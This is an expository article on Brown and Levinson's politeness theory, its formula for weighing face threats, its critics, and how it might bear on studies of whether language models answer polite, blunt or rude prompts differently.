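# Brown and Levinson's politeness theory as a guide to how language models respond to tone

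## Face, directness and tone

Politeness theory tries to explain why people so rarely ask for things in the fewest possible words. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the core of it in 1978 and reissued it as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987. They found that speakers of unrelated languages soften what they say in strikingly similar ways, and they traced this to a shared concern for face, the public self-image that a person claims and wants others to respect. The theory is about how people talk to each other, but some researchers and users now borrow it to guess whether a language model will give a better answer to a polite, blunt or rude request.

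Take somebody who is stuck on a paragraph and wants help with it:

- "Explain this."
- "Could you explain this?"
- "You're good at this stuff, help a friend out and explain this one?"
- "I've read this three times and I'm still lost."
- "Explain this, if you're not too stupid."

"Explain this" sounds curt from a stranger, though colleagues who share a desk wouldn't notice it. "Could you explain this?" is unlikely to offend almost anywhere. The friendly version works if the two people are already on friendly terms. The remark about reading it three times contains no request, so the colleague has to work out that the speaker wants help, and can pretend not to have noticed. The insult may bring a refusal, a grudging answer, or a laugh if the two of them talk like that every day.

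The effect of any of this on a language model is much less obvious. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested rude and polite requests on one model. They remarked that a politeness phrase is "just a string of words" to the model and that they did not know whether the phrase's emotional charge matters. Still, changing the words of a request can change the response. The insult might change the answer even though there is nobody to offend, and the hint might produce sympathy when the user wanted an explanation.

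### Face

Brown and Levinson took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who set it out in a 1955 essay. Goffman wrote in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) that a person in any encounter acts out a "line", a pattern of words and behaviour that conveys a view of the situation and of everyone in it. Face is the positive social value that the person claims through that line. Goffman called face "on loan" from society. It depends on other people's support, which they can withdraw at any moment.

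People protect their own face and try to spare everyone else's, so each participant accepts the others' performances, whether or not anyone believes them. Goffman noted that street salesmen exploit this by committing themselves so far to a pitch that there will be a scene unless the customer buys, and the customer buys to spare them. He also noted that people take more care over the feelings of the powerful, and quoted a senior civil servant's advice that a junior clerk's feelings need no regard, while a Permanent Secretary's are a principal element in the situation.

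Goffman wrote that a person who loses face when others fail to support it may become confused and flustered, and that the shock can "momentarily incapacitate him as an interactant". Many predictions about language models assume that a hearer performs worse after being insulted, and Goffman's claim is an early form of that assumption. However, he was describing embarrassment in conversation and took no measurements.

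Brown and Levinson divided face into two wants. Positive face is the want to be liked, approved of and included, and negative face is the want to act freely, without imposition. Some acts inherently conflict with these wants, and Brown and Levinson called them face-threatening acts. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it limits what the hearer is free to do next, while criticism threatens positive face. An act can also threaten the speaker's own face. Speakers who apologize lose some positive face, according to the teaching site eLanguages, because they admit an imposition and ask for an acceptance that the hearer may refuse.

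The ways of asking for an explanation fit the theory's main options. "Explain this" is bald on record, meaning that nothing softens it. "Could you explain this?" is negative politeness, which softens the threat to negative face. It uses conventional indirectness, a fixed indirect form that everyone reads as a request. The appeal to friendship is positive politeness. The remark about reading the paragraph three times is off record, because the speaker could deny having asked for anything. Brown and Levinson argue that speakers choose among these options by the weightiness of the threat, which depends on social distance, relative power and the size of the favour. The insult is not on their list, because their subject was the "principles for constructing polite speech".

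### How hearers find the request

A speech act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as asking, promising or warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the content of such an act from its force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content but different forces. The words alone often don't determine the force. For example, "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, an order or a threat. In an indirect speech act, a speaker performs one act by performing another. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request by asking about ability.

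The best-known explanation of how hearers cope with this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people treat conversation as a joint effort, and so expect each contribution to be informative enough, true, relevant and clear. When a speaker openly departs from one of these expectations, the hearer assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a meaning that would explain the departure. Grice's example is a teacher's reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and regular attendance and says nothing else. The teacher must know more than that and has bothered to write, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

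Grice framed these expectations around the efficient exchange of information. He mentioned "Be polite" separately, as a different kind of rule that people also normally follow and that can also lead hearers to unstated meanings. Brown and Levinson developed this idea. If only information mattered, nine of the eleven words in "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly explain this?" would be unnecessary. The hearer looks for a reason for the extra words and finds one in the speaker's concern for face.

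Few people go through that reasoning for a familiar phrase like "Can you". In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka asked speakers of Hebrew and English to rate how direct different requests were. On her scale, where higher numbers mean less direct, conventional forms like "Can you" averaged 3.0 in Hebrew and 2.7 in English, while hints reached 7.1 and 6.4, so her raters heard "Can you" as close to a direct request. In another experiment, she gave people such sentences without context. Half found "can you open the window" ambiguous between a question and a request, but everyone took it as a request once she added "please".

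"Please" softens a request and also makes it easier to recognize as one, even in an imperative. "Shut the door" might be an order or a piece of advice, as Ruytenbeek (2024) observes in *Indirectness*, but "Please shut the door" is more clearly a request. Anyone who adds "please" to a prompt and sees a better answer has therefore made the request clearer as well as more polite.

### Direct, polite and impolite

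Directness is how openly the words state what the speaker wants, while politeness is a judgement people make about those words in a particular setting. Ruytenbeek reviewed several decades of research and concluded that greater indirectness is not associated with greater perceived politeness. For example, "Sleep well!" is an imperative, but people don't mind it. "Could you make any more noise?", said to a neighbour who is drilling, has the grammar of a courteous request but means the opposite of what it says.

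Blum-Kulka's raters in both Hebrew and English still judged direct requests impolite and conventionally indirect ones, such as "Can you", the most polite. They rated hints, the most indirect requests, as less polite than the conventional forms. Blum-Kulka's explanation was that hearers have to work out what a hint means, while the most polite request looks indirect but takes no effort to decode. Americans rated hints as more polite than Israelis did, which Blum-Kulka connected with the value Hebrew speakers place on *dugri*, or straight, talk.

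Impoliteness, by contrast, is an attack on face. In Lancaster University's *Strategies*, the linguist Jonathan Culpeper lists ways to attack it, including name-calling, snubbing, ridicule, frightening the other person and politeness so insincere that it hurts. He also includes the absence of expected politeness, as when somebody gets a present and doesn't thank the giver. Only the setting can show whether such an omission is blunt or rude. Culpeper warns against counting every insult in a text as an offence, since friends call one another names to show that they are friends. Nor does he find that offence simply rises with directness. The two studies he cites on whether direct wording, such as "Leave", offends more than "would you mind leaving?" gave mixed results, and in one of them the effect depended on how close the people were.

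In Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, Culpeper goes further and makes emotion part of the definition, so that behaviour is impolite if it offends at least one participant or people presume that it does. Taken strictly, this leaves it unclear whether anyone can be impolite to a language model, though a user can certainly type words that would be impolite to a person. Politeness research has been moving away from judging words on their own. Brown (2017), reviewing forty years of it in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a shift towards seeing politeness as something that people negotiate in interaction, within a culture. In tests on models, experimenters have to judge words on their own, because they write a sentence, label it "polite" or "rude", and send it to the model outside any relationship.

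### Tone

Tone, the broadest of these terms, covers the whole social manner of a prompt, from flattery to threat, while the task stays the same. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) put seven openings before the same questions. The last two columns of the table below describe those openings in terms from politeness research.

| Label | Words from the opening | Form of the request | What it would do to a person's face |
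|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "Oh flawless, brilliant system" | Imperative with "please" | Lavish approval, aimed at positive face |
| Very polite | "could you kindly help me" | Question | Deference, aimed at negative face |
| Polite | "Thank you for your assistance" | Imperative with "please" | Light softening |
| Neutral | "Provide the single letter" | Imperative | No softening |
| Rude | "Do not waste my time" | Imperative | Impatience and contempt |
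| Very rude | "Are you completely stupid?" | Imperative after an insult | Attack on positive face |
| Threatening | "You must answer this instantly" | Statement of obligation | Attack on negative face |

Only the very polite opening uses conventional indirectness. The polite, neutral and rude openings are all imperatives, so they differ in courtesy but hardly at all in directness. Testing prompts like these can show a good deal about how models respond to flattery and abuse, but very little about whether "Could you explain this?" works better than "Explain this". The meaning of "neutral" also varies, since Dobariya and Kumar used it in their earlier study for a question with no opening at all.

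### What a model is, and how people test one

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. If people on forums answer courteous questions at length and answer abuse with abuse, a model that predicts forum text well has to reproduce some of those habits. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it to imitate example answers, then use feedback from human raters or automatic checks to make some kinds of answer more likely. This can weaken habits from the first stage, for instance if raters favour patient replies to angry users, and it can also create new ones.

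Kumar and Dobariya relay an explanation that models are sensitive to tone because training on feedback from human raters exposes them to vast amounts of human dialogue. This seems to misplace the exposure, since most of the dialogue comes in the first stage of training, and raters mostly score answers that the model itself has produced. Either stage could produce an effect of tone.

In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, each prompt, the text that a model receives, contained the opening, a question with four possible answers, and a standing instruction to act as a tutor, reason step by step and finish with one letter. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of 15,900 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to compare models or prompts. Kumar and Dobariya took ten questions from each subject, 570 in all. A program picks out the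 letter in each response and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of matches, and random guessing would get about a quarter right.

Checking only the letter of a multiple-choice answer makes scoring simple, but it leaves out other reactions to tone. An offended colleague might well give the right answer, but briefly and coldly, and this kind of test would not detect that reaction.

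### From speakers to models

Suppose someone predicts that blunt prompts will do less harm in Hebrew than in English, because Hebrew speakers prize straight talk. The prediction sounds like a direct application of politeness theory, but it depends on four separate claims:

1. Speakers soften requests because requests threaten face. This is Brown and Levinson's own territory.
2. Hearers who get an unsoftened request help less, or less well. Brown and Levinson wrote about how people construct polite speech, so this needs evidence of its own.
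3. The size of that reaction follows the norms of the language. Here the Hebrew example already wobbles, since Blum-Kulka's Hebrew raters, for all their regard for straight talk, judged direct requests impolite too.
4. A model that has learned from text in a language responds to tone as its speakers would, and the response shows up in whatever the test measures.

Any of the four claims could be false while the others are true. A successful prediction wouldn't establish all four, because tone might affect a model for reasons unrelated to face. Tone may also have little effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three models and found mostly small differences that could be due to chance. Where an effect does appear, Dobariya and Kumar suggest looking at perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, because earlier work had linked less surprising prompts to better performance.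 If perplexity explains the effect, an unusual compliment could reduce performance as much as an unusual insult.

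## Working out which strategy the theory predicts

Brown and Levinson's theory applies to a speaker who has something awkward to say and must decide how to put it. They built it in *Universals in language usage* (1978) from a detailed study of three unrelated languages: English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. The 1987 book is essentially the same text. According to Chen's *Chinese Politeness*, the main addition was a 54-page introduction about research done since 1978. In it, Brown and Levinson answered their critics and conceded some points.

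### The speaker and the threat

Brown and Levinson's imaginary speaker, the Model Person, is rational in the narrow sense of working out which means will best achieve a given aim. The Model Person also has both face wants, which Brown and Levinson define more precisely than the usual glosses do. Negative face is the want that one's "actions be unimpeded by others". Positive face is the want that one's "wants be desirable to at least some others". In one of the book's examples, a keen gardener is pleased when visitors admire her roses, because they value what she has worked for.

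Even a selfish speaker has reason to protect the hearer's face, since people whose face is attacked tend to defend it by attacking back. But many everyday acts threaten face. Brown and Levinson sort these acts by whose face is at risk and which kind of face it is. Requests and criticism threaten the hearer's face, while accepting an offer or confessing threatens the speaker's. Accepting an offer creates a debt that restricts the speaker's freedom, and a confession damages the speaker's standing.

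Many acts belong in more than one group. Lim's *A New Model of Politeness in Discourse* (1988) gives the example "Can you do it again, please?", which is a request but also implies that the hearer's work wasn't good enough. Brown and Levinson recognized such overlaps, including complaints and interruptions. Lim objects that their calculation still allows for only one threat at a time, and that adding the two threats together would make as little sense as adding a person's weight to their height. In their 1987 introduction, Brown and Levinson said they thought they had relied too much on sorting utterances into speech acts, when the force of an utterance is often unsettled.

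### Five options and their payoffs

The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face* illustrates all five options with the example of discovering at a bus stop that you have no money. The table adds the main advantage and disadvantage of each option.

| Option | At the bus stop | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "Give me some money!" | Speed, clarity, a name for frankness | The hearer's face gets no protection |
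| Positive politeness | "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow" | The favour looks normal between friends | The hearer may not feel like a friend |
| Negative politeness | "Could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" | The hearer gets respect and a way out | More words, and more distance |
| Off record | "Oh no, I'm out of cash" | The speaker can deny having asked | The hearer may miss the hint, or pretend to |
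| Not doing the act | Walk home | No threat to anyone's face | No money |

Bald requests make most sense when nobody has time to worry about face. Chen gives the example of a drowning man, who shouts "Help!" instead of making a polite request. Lim adds the case of military training, where everybody accepts that instructors give orders.

Brown and Levinson list fifteen tactics of positive politeness. A speaker can notice something about the hearer, joke, look for agreement, give reasons, or use in-group words such as "mate". The speaker can also present an activity as shared when only one person will do it. For example, "Let's have a cookie, then" can mean that the speaker wants a cookie. All of these tactics treat the hearer as someone whose wants the speaker knows and shares.

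The ten tactics of negative politeness keep more distance between speaker and hearer. They include conventional indirectness, hedges, pessimism about the answer, deference and apology. A speaker might ask for "a tiny bit of paper", begin with "I'm sure you must be very busy, but", or admit a debt with "I'll never be able to repay you". Speakers can also use impersonal forms or state a general rule. A parent who corrects a child with "We don't sit on tables, we sit on chairs" presents the instruction as how people behave rather than as one person's will.

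Hints are the simplest way to go off record, and the catalogue also lists irony, metaphor, rhetorical questions, understatement and unfinished sentences. A teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives "It's so hot in here" as a way to get somebody to turn on the air conditioning. It also suggests that a hint is a kind of negative politeness, since the hearer can treat it as a remark about the weather. That makes the boundary between going off record and negative politeness less clear than the table implies.

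Brown and Levinson rank the options by how much they protect face, from bald on record at the bottom to saying nothing at the top. They argue that a careful speaker doesn't always choose the safest one, partly because safe options take effort and make the message less clear. People also like some friendliness, which a very cautious request doesn't offer. Most importantly, too much caution suggests that the threat to face is greater than it is. If you apologize at length before asking a close friend for a pen, the friend may wonder whether you've fallen out, or what else you are about to ask for. So the Model Person uses only as much protection as the threat requires.

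### The formula

Brown and Levinson call the size of the threat its weightiness, and calculate it as follows:

W(x) = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R(x)

S is the speaker, H is the hearer and x is the act.

D is the social distance between the two people. It depends on how often they deal with each other and on what they exchange when they do. Distance is the same in both directions, so D(S,H) equals D(H,S).

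P is the hearer's power over the speaker. The lecture notes *Politeness and Power* quote the book's definition of it as the degree to which the hearer can impose "his own plans and his self-evaluation" at the speaker's expense. P is high when a clerk asks the manager for something and low when the manager asks the clerk.

R is how much the act imposes, by the standards of a particular culture and situation. For a request, Brown and Levinson rank impositions by the services and goods the hearer would have to give up, including time. For criticism, R depends on the pain it causes, meaning the gap between how the hearer wants to appear and how the criticism makes them look. Cultures rank impositions differently, and they can also differ in the usual distance and power between people.

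All three values are those the speaker and hearer take for granted in the situation, which may differ from what an outsider would assume from their jobs. A bank manager usually has power over a clerk, but the clerk may hold the power in a meeting about a strike.

### Two requests, with numbers

Lim compares two of Brown and Levinson's examples. In one, somebody exclaims at a friend's haircut and then mentions coming to borrow some flour. In the other, somebody asks a stranger of higher standing for a tiny bit of paper.

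Suppose each factor is scored from 1 to 5, with a power score of 3 meaning equal power. Suppose also that speakers go bald on record when the scores total 4 or less, use positive politeness from 5 to 8 and negative politeness from 9 to 12, hint when the total is 13 or 14, and say nothing at 15. Brown and Levinson don't provide these scores or cut-offs.

| Request | D | P | R | W | Predicted option |
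|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour, from a friend | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Positive politeness |
| Paper, from a powerful stranger | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | Negative politeness |
| A car for the weekend, from the same friend | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Negative politeness |

The paper is a smaller favour than the flour, but it calls for a more cautious request because distance and power outweigh the size of the favour. A favour as big as the car can push a speaker towards caution even with a friend.

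The exact numbers mean little, because social distance and the size of a favour have no common unit. Scoring the flour 2 and the paper 1 shows only that the flour is the bigger favour, and scores of 10 and 1 would give the same ranking. But with those scores, the total is 14 for the flour and 11 for the paper, which reverses the prediction. The theory would then predict that you hint to your friend about the flour and ask the stranger outright for the paper.

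The theory clearly predicts which of two requests weighs more only when one scores at least as high as the other on every factor. Borrowing a car from a friend must weigh more than borrowing flour from that friend, whatever the scale, since distance and power stay the same. Comparing the flour request with the paper request depends on how the factors trade off, which the formula doesn't settle. A good test therefore changes one factor and keeps the other two fixed.

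Brown and Levinson said that simple addition seemed to work surprisingly well, but allowed that the real combination might be more complicated.

### What the theory predicts, and for whom

The theory predicts that if distance, power or imposition increases and nothing else changes, speakers will choose an option that protects face at least as well as before. They may stay with the same option, because there are only five and each covers a range of situations. In the example above, the speaker could ask the powerful stranger for a slightly bigger favour than paper and still use negative politeness.

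The theory also predicts that hearers can run the calculation backwards. Brown and Levinson compare "Excuse me, would you by any chance have the time?" with "Got the time, mate?" Both requests impose very little. If the two people are of similar standing, the remaining difference must be distance, so the first speaker sounds like a stranger and the second sounds like a friend, or like someone who would be happy to be taken for one. The wording alone gives the hearer only a rough idea of the total, so the hearer needs to know two of the factors to infer the third.

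Speakers can take advantage of this. Someone who calls a stranger "mate" may be trying to reduce the distance, and someone who asks for "a tiny bit" of another person's afternoon is trying to make the imposition look smaller. Familiar language can also be used in an unfriendly way. The Hong Kong Polytechnic page describes a French teacher who was annoyed by bad service and called the waiter *tu*, the familiar word for "you", where he would have expected the formal *vous*, and he presumably didn't take it as friendly.

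The formula does not include how well the hearer then does what the speaker asks. The speaker estimates W before the hearer has done anything, and uses it to choose a way of asking. Brown and Levinson do assume that the Model Person asks in order to get something, so an approach that regularly failed would be irrational. But that assumption does not predict that a colleague will explain a paragraph more accurately after "could you".

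The closest evidence comes from Clark and Schunk's *Polite responses to polite requests* (1980). As Chen describes their work, they argued that people's replies to a request depend partly on how polite they judge the request to be. They studied how polite the replies were, which leaves open whether politer requests also get more useful replies.

### Do the three factors add up?

Reasonable evidence supports the idea that bigger impositions produce more softening. In *Politeness in Increasing Degrees of Imposition*, Matsumoto-Gray (2009) interviewed people about a protest by the mayor of Salt Lake City, Rocky Anderson, against President Bush. She designed each question to be more imposing than the last and to draw answers that also threatened face. Politeness generally rose with imposition. Distance and power gave what she calls surprising results, and she suggests that politeness may depend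 more directly on how much the speaker has invested in the exchange. However, the more imposing questions always came later, so imposition rose together with time spent talking to the interviewer.

The psychologists Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang made a more direct test in the United States and South Korea. In *Politeness as Universal* (1990), they studied how people in both countries judged different ways of making a request, and what they inferred about power and distance from the form a speaker used. In *Interpersonal Underpinnings of Request Strategies* (1992), they described situations that varied in power, distance and size of request, and asked people what they would say. Politeness broadly varied with all three factors in the expected direction, though the hearer's status affected the Koreans more than the Americans. Raising one factor tended to make less difference when another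 was already high, so the effects did not simply add up.

That is weaker evidence against adding the factors than it seems, because experimenters can't observe weightiness, only the words that people choose. Speakers who are already apologizing to a powerful stranger have few ways left to become more polite, so their wording may hardly change even if the threat increases by the full amount. Any scale with a ceiling produces this pattern. It would be much worse for the theory if a factor changed direction, because no choice of scale could reconcile that with a simple sum. This would happen, for instance, if distance made people more polite to their superiors and less polite to their juniors.

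Lim's own model comes close to such a reversal. He proposed that distance increases the duty to protect negative face and reduces the duty to protect positive face. If so, people should be more deferential to strangers and warmer to friends, and the two effects could cancel out in an experiment that combines deference and warmth into one politeness score. He ran one experiment on small talk, with no face-threatening act in it, and another on acts that did threaten face. In both, people used positive and negative politeness together, and the amounts varied with distance and power. In the second experiment, they also varied with how much the act threatened each kind of face and how verbally aggressive the speaker was.

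Lim concluded that the results favoured his model and counted against Brown and Levinson's. The small-talk experiment shows that people are polite even when they have nothing awkward to say. Lim's everyday example is someone who gets help and then leaves with only a "see you later". It isn't obvious which face-threatening act the missing "thank you" should have softened. Still, these cases limit the theory's range more than they undermine its prediction for requests.

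Verbal aggressiveness raises a different problem because it is a trait of the speaker, and the formula has no term for it. According to Lim, Leslie Baxter found a similar problem in 1984 when she asked people how likely they were to use various strategies. Their gender predicted their answers as well as distance did, and better than power or the size of the threat. Her data were self-reports, though, and people may describe themselves as more courteous than they are.

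Brown and Levinson argue that distance, power and imposition account for the other relevant features of a situation. In the 1987 introduction they accepted that some further factors might matter, such as how much the two people like each other or whether anyone else is listening. This concession is sensible, but the formula becomes hard to test if a missing factor can explain every failure. Anyone making a prediction ought therefore to name the factors that count before collecting the data.

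### Does the ranking hold?

The theory's ranking of strategies has less support than its sum of distance, power and imposition. The theory says hints protect face best, ahead of negative politeness, but Blum-Kulka's Hebrew and English raters found hints less polite than requests with "can you", a form of negative politeness. Holtgraves and Yang also found that hints didn't rank highest.

Blum-Kulka attributed this to the effort of working out what a hint means, but left open whether clarity is part of politeness everywhere or whether cultures differ in how much they value it. Either way, the original ranking underestimates a drawback of the hint in the bus-stop example.

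One possible defence of the ranking is that raters and speakers are answering different questions. Brown and Levinson ranked the options by how well they guard against a loss of face, whereas experimenters usually ask people how polite a sentence sounds. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that the theory is about softening face threats, which isn't the same as politeness. In their view, the people in a conversation settle what counts as polite, and analysts shouldn't try to predict it. This would explain some ratings that don't fit the ranking, but it would also mean that the theory doesn't tell us what people will find polite.

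Politeness varies a good deal even within a single option. Clark and Schunk found that, of two questions that serve as requests, "Can you tell me where Jordan Hall is?" was more polite than "Shouldn't you tell me where Jordan Hall is?" They argued that a request is more polite, within reason, when its literal meaning implies more benefit to the listener. "Can you" allows that the listener may be unable to help, while "Shouldn't you" suggests that the listener has neglected a duty. An experimenter who treats all indirect questions as equivalent will miss these differences.

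The evidence that is hardest to fit to the theory is that speakers mix strategies. Lim cites work by Robert Craig and colleagues and by Susan Shimanoff, who found positive and negative politeness together in the same talk. Sometimes a single phrase combines both. A speaker who asks "Would you mind doing a favor for me?" acknowledges the imposition, but by calling it a "favor" also presumes a relationship in which people do each other favours.

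Brown and Levinson allowed some mixing of strategies. A speaker could soften a warm remark with a hedge, or alternate between warmth and distance during a conversation. But Lim points out that they still expected one main strategy at any moment. In the 1987 introduction, they admitted that they may have been wrong to put positive politeness, negative politeness and hints on a single scale as if speakers had to pick one. Without that scale, the theory can still predict that heavier threats bring more softening, but it is much less able to predict which kind.

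### Why insults fall outside

With the scores in the worked example, the lightest possible threat has a weight of 3. At that weight the speaker has no reason to soften the request, so the theory predicts a bald "explain this". No values of D, P and R would predict "explain this, you idiot", because the formula measures how much protection the hearer's face needs, and an insult is meant to attack it.

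The model's assumptions also rule out insults. The Model Person wants to get something done while keeping everybody's face intact. In *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, Pinker objects that Brown and Levinson, like Grice, assume that people in conversation always cooperate, when their goals can also conflict. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague may be rational about it, but isn't the kind of speaker Brown and Levinson had in mind.

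Brown and Levinson did cover one way of being rude, which is choosing a strategy that doesn't fit the relationship. Examples are the French teacher's *tu* and icy formality towards a close friend. The words would be harmless elsewhere, but they offend because they don't suit the relationship. This explains why a cold "Would you be so kind as to move your feet?" is rude between brothers, but it doesn't explain plain name-calling.

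*Towards an Anatomy of Impoliteness* (Culpeper, 1996) inverts Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies to describe impoliteness. Bald on record impoliteness is an open attack, made where face matters and the speaker means to damage it. Those two conditions distinguish it from the drowning man's "Help!", which is just as blunt. Positive impoliteness, such as snubbing and name-calling, attacks the want for approval, while negative impoliteness includes frightening people or getting in their way. The remaining two strategies are mock politeness and withholding expected politeness, as in Lim's case of the missing thanks.

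Chen counts Culpeper's framework among those that complement Brown and Levinson's theory rather than compete with it. The two do fit together, but Culpeper's categories are good for describing an attack once it has happened, and they have no equivalent of W for predicting when one will happen or how severe it will be. He does suggest that powerful people have more freedom to be impolite because they can stop weaker people from retaliating. One of his main examples is army training, where recruits can't safely answer a sergeant who abuses them. Brown and Levinson would expect the sergeant to be blunt, since the recruits have little power over him, but their theory doesn't explain the abuse.

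In his book *Impoliteness* (2011), Culpeper relied less on Brown and Levinson's two kinds of face and paid more attention to wording that people regularly use to offend. The patterns he collected include insulting forms of address ("you idiot"), dismissals ("get lost"), silencers ("shut up"), threats, and condescending remarks ("that's childish"). He also distinguished impoliteness that vents anger, impoliteness that entertains an audience, and coercive impoliteness, which speakers use to get their own way. A user who types "answer me properly, you useless thing" may be venting anger or trying to coerce the model, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

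## Establishing what the theory claims about different languages

Brown and Levinson meant the Model Person to stand for a competent adult speaker of any language. Their evidence was that speakers of English, Tamil and Tzeltal use many of the same devices. A Tamil speaker addresses one respected person with the plural "you", much as a French speaker says *vous*. A Tzeltal speaker may ask for "a little" of something, like the English speaker who wanted a tiny bit of paper. In an abstract on the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' page *Penelope Brown*, they write of "general pan-human principles of social interaction" beneath the apparent diversity of manners. They never claimed that a polite sentence stays polite in a word-for-word translation.

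### What stays the same and what varies

| Part of the theory | Held to be universal | Left to each community |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Everyone has positive and negative face wants | Where a person's territory ends, and which qualities deserve approval |
| Reasoning | Speakers choose means that suit their aims, and hearers assume this | What people aim for in a given encounter |
| Face-threatening acts | Some acts run against face wants | Which acts do so, and how badly |
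| Weightiness | Distance, power and imposition determine it | The values of all three |
| Strategies | Heavier threats call for more protection, in the same order | The words and grammar that carry out each strategy |

In their 1987 introduction, Brown and Levinson also expected communities to differ in who has a special right to have their face protected and which personal styles people admire.

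On the invented scale used earlier, a request to borrow a neighbour's ladder can score differently in different places. In a village where neighbours walk in and out of each other's houses, distance might be 1, power 3 (meaning equal) and the imposition 1, for a total of 5. That predicts positive politeness, such as "Lend us your ladder, mate." In a block of flats where neighbours only nod to each other, distance might be 4 and the imposition 2, with power still 3, for a total of 9. That predicts negative politeness, such as "Could I possibly borrow your ladder?" Both speakers reason in the same way, and they may well speak the same language.

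The theory doesn't rank languages by directness, because distance, power and imposition belong to people and situations, and no language has a fixed value for any of them. If speakers of one language make more direct requests on average, they may be closer to the people they ask or see the favour as smaller, or the researcher may have recorded them in more relaxed settings. When all three values match, the theory gives no reason to expect speakers of one language to protect face less than speakers of another.

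Three languages are a small sample for a claim about all of humanity. Douglas Glick complained in 1996 that Brown and Levinson had fitted examples from each language to strategies they had already decided on. Lim Beng Soon (not the Lim of the 1988 model) replies in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that Brown and Levinson only set out to show that three very different languages can use the same strategies. The defence is fair, but it weakens the claim, because evidence that three languages can share a set of strategies doesn't show that every language must.

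### Ethos

Brown and Levinson used the word "ethos" for the general manner of interaction in a group, which might strike a visitor as warm, stiff or deferential. They traced it to the typical levels of imposition, social distance and power difference in the group. In what they called positive-politeness cultures, people treat most favours as small, keep little distance and give little weight to differences in power. Their examples included the western United States and the Mbuti of central Africa. In negative-politeness cultures, the typical threat to face is greater and people keep their distance. Their examples included the British, as Americans see them, and the Japanese, as the British see them.

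Those qualifications are partly a joke, but they matter because a visitor who finds a group stand-offish is comparing it with home. The same group can look formal to one visitor and casual to another.

A positive-politeness culture isn't necessarily blunt, either. "Lend us your ladder, mate" is an imperative, so anyone who counts only grammatical forms will record it as direct, even though "mate" softens it. In such a count, a group that softens requests mainly with warmth will look more direct than one that uses "could you", even if both take equal care of face.

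### Differences among speakers of one language

Brown and Levinson expected ethos to vary within a society as well. They suggested that dominant groups tend towards negative politeness, keeping their distance and resenting impositions, while the groups beneath them tend towards positive politeness and solidarity. They also drew examples of unequal treatment from Tamil-speaking India, where lower castes showed deference to higher castes and received much less in return. In both cases the speakers share a language, and their politeness varies with the group they belong to or the person they are talking to.

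Politeness can also vary by gender among speakers of one language. Brown (1980), in *How and why are women more polite*, applied the model to men and women in Tenejapa, a Tzeltal-speaking community. The women used more positive and more negative politeness than the men, which makes it hard to give a single description of politeness in Tzeltal.

Habits of politeness also change over time, as Inoue (2013) found by tracing the use of honorifics, forms that mark respect, over more than fifty years in the Japanese city of Okazaki. Mills, in *English Politeness and Class*, uses the example of a Mexican wave, which spreads through a football crowd with nobody directing it but would be out of place in a theatre. People pick up what is appropriate from those around them, and a speaker of English belongs to many groups whose norms can differ.

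The theory therefore can't predict anything about "English speakers" or "Japanese speakers" until a setting is specified. The linguists discussed below go further, arguing that the theory's basic parts are flawed and that better values for distance, power and imposition wouldn't fix the problem.

### Japanese: "Today is Saturday"

In Japanese, even a remark about the day of the week shows how the speaker stands in relation to the listener. "Today is Saturday" can be *kyoo wa doyoobi da* to a friend, but the last word becomes *desu* in polite speech and *degozaimasu* in very formal speech. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, pointed out that the remark threatens nobody's face, so the polite endings can't be there to soften a threat. She concluded that Japanese speakers care most about their position in relation to others. She wrote that negative face, the want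 to preserve one's own territory, "seems alien to Japanese".

Sachiko Ide's *Formal forms and discernment* (1989) made a more general argument from similar material. In Japanese, "I'll go" is *iku* among friends. *Iki-masu* adds formality towards the listener, and *mairi-masu* also lowers the speaker. Ide used the term discernment, or *wakimae*, for speakers' use of the forms that the relationship and the setting require. She contrasted it with volition, in which speakers choose a tactic, such as joking or sounding pessimistic, to get their message accepted. She and four colleagues, including Beverly Hill, had argued in 1986 that discernment underlies politeness everywhere but is more prominent in Japanese, while volition is more prominent in American English.

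Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato replied in 1997, and again in 2004, that the weightiness formula already covers honorifics. When the listener is powerful, P is high, so the total is high even for a harmless remark. On the invented scale, telling a powerful stranger that it's Saturday could score 5 for distance, 5 for power and 1 for imposition. The total of 11 is well within the range for negative politeness.

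This reply proves too much, because the same total should make an English speaker say something like "I'm terribly sorry, but I'm afraid it's Saturday". English speakers may add "sir", but they don't apologize for saying what day it is. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, makes the underlying objection that the formula weighs threats, and Fukada and Asato don't explain why this remark is a threat.

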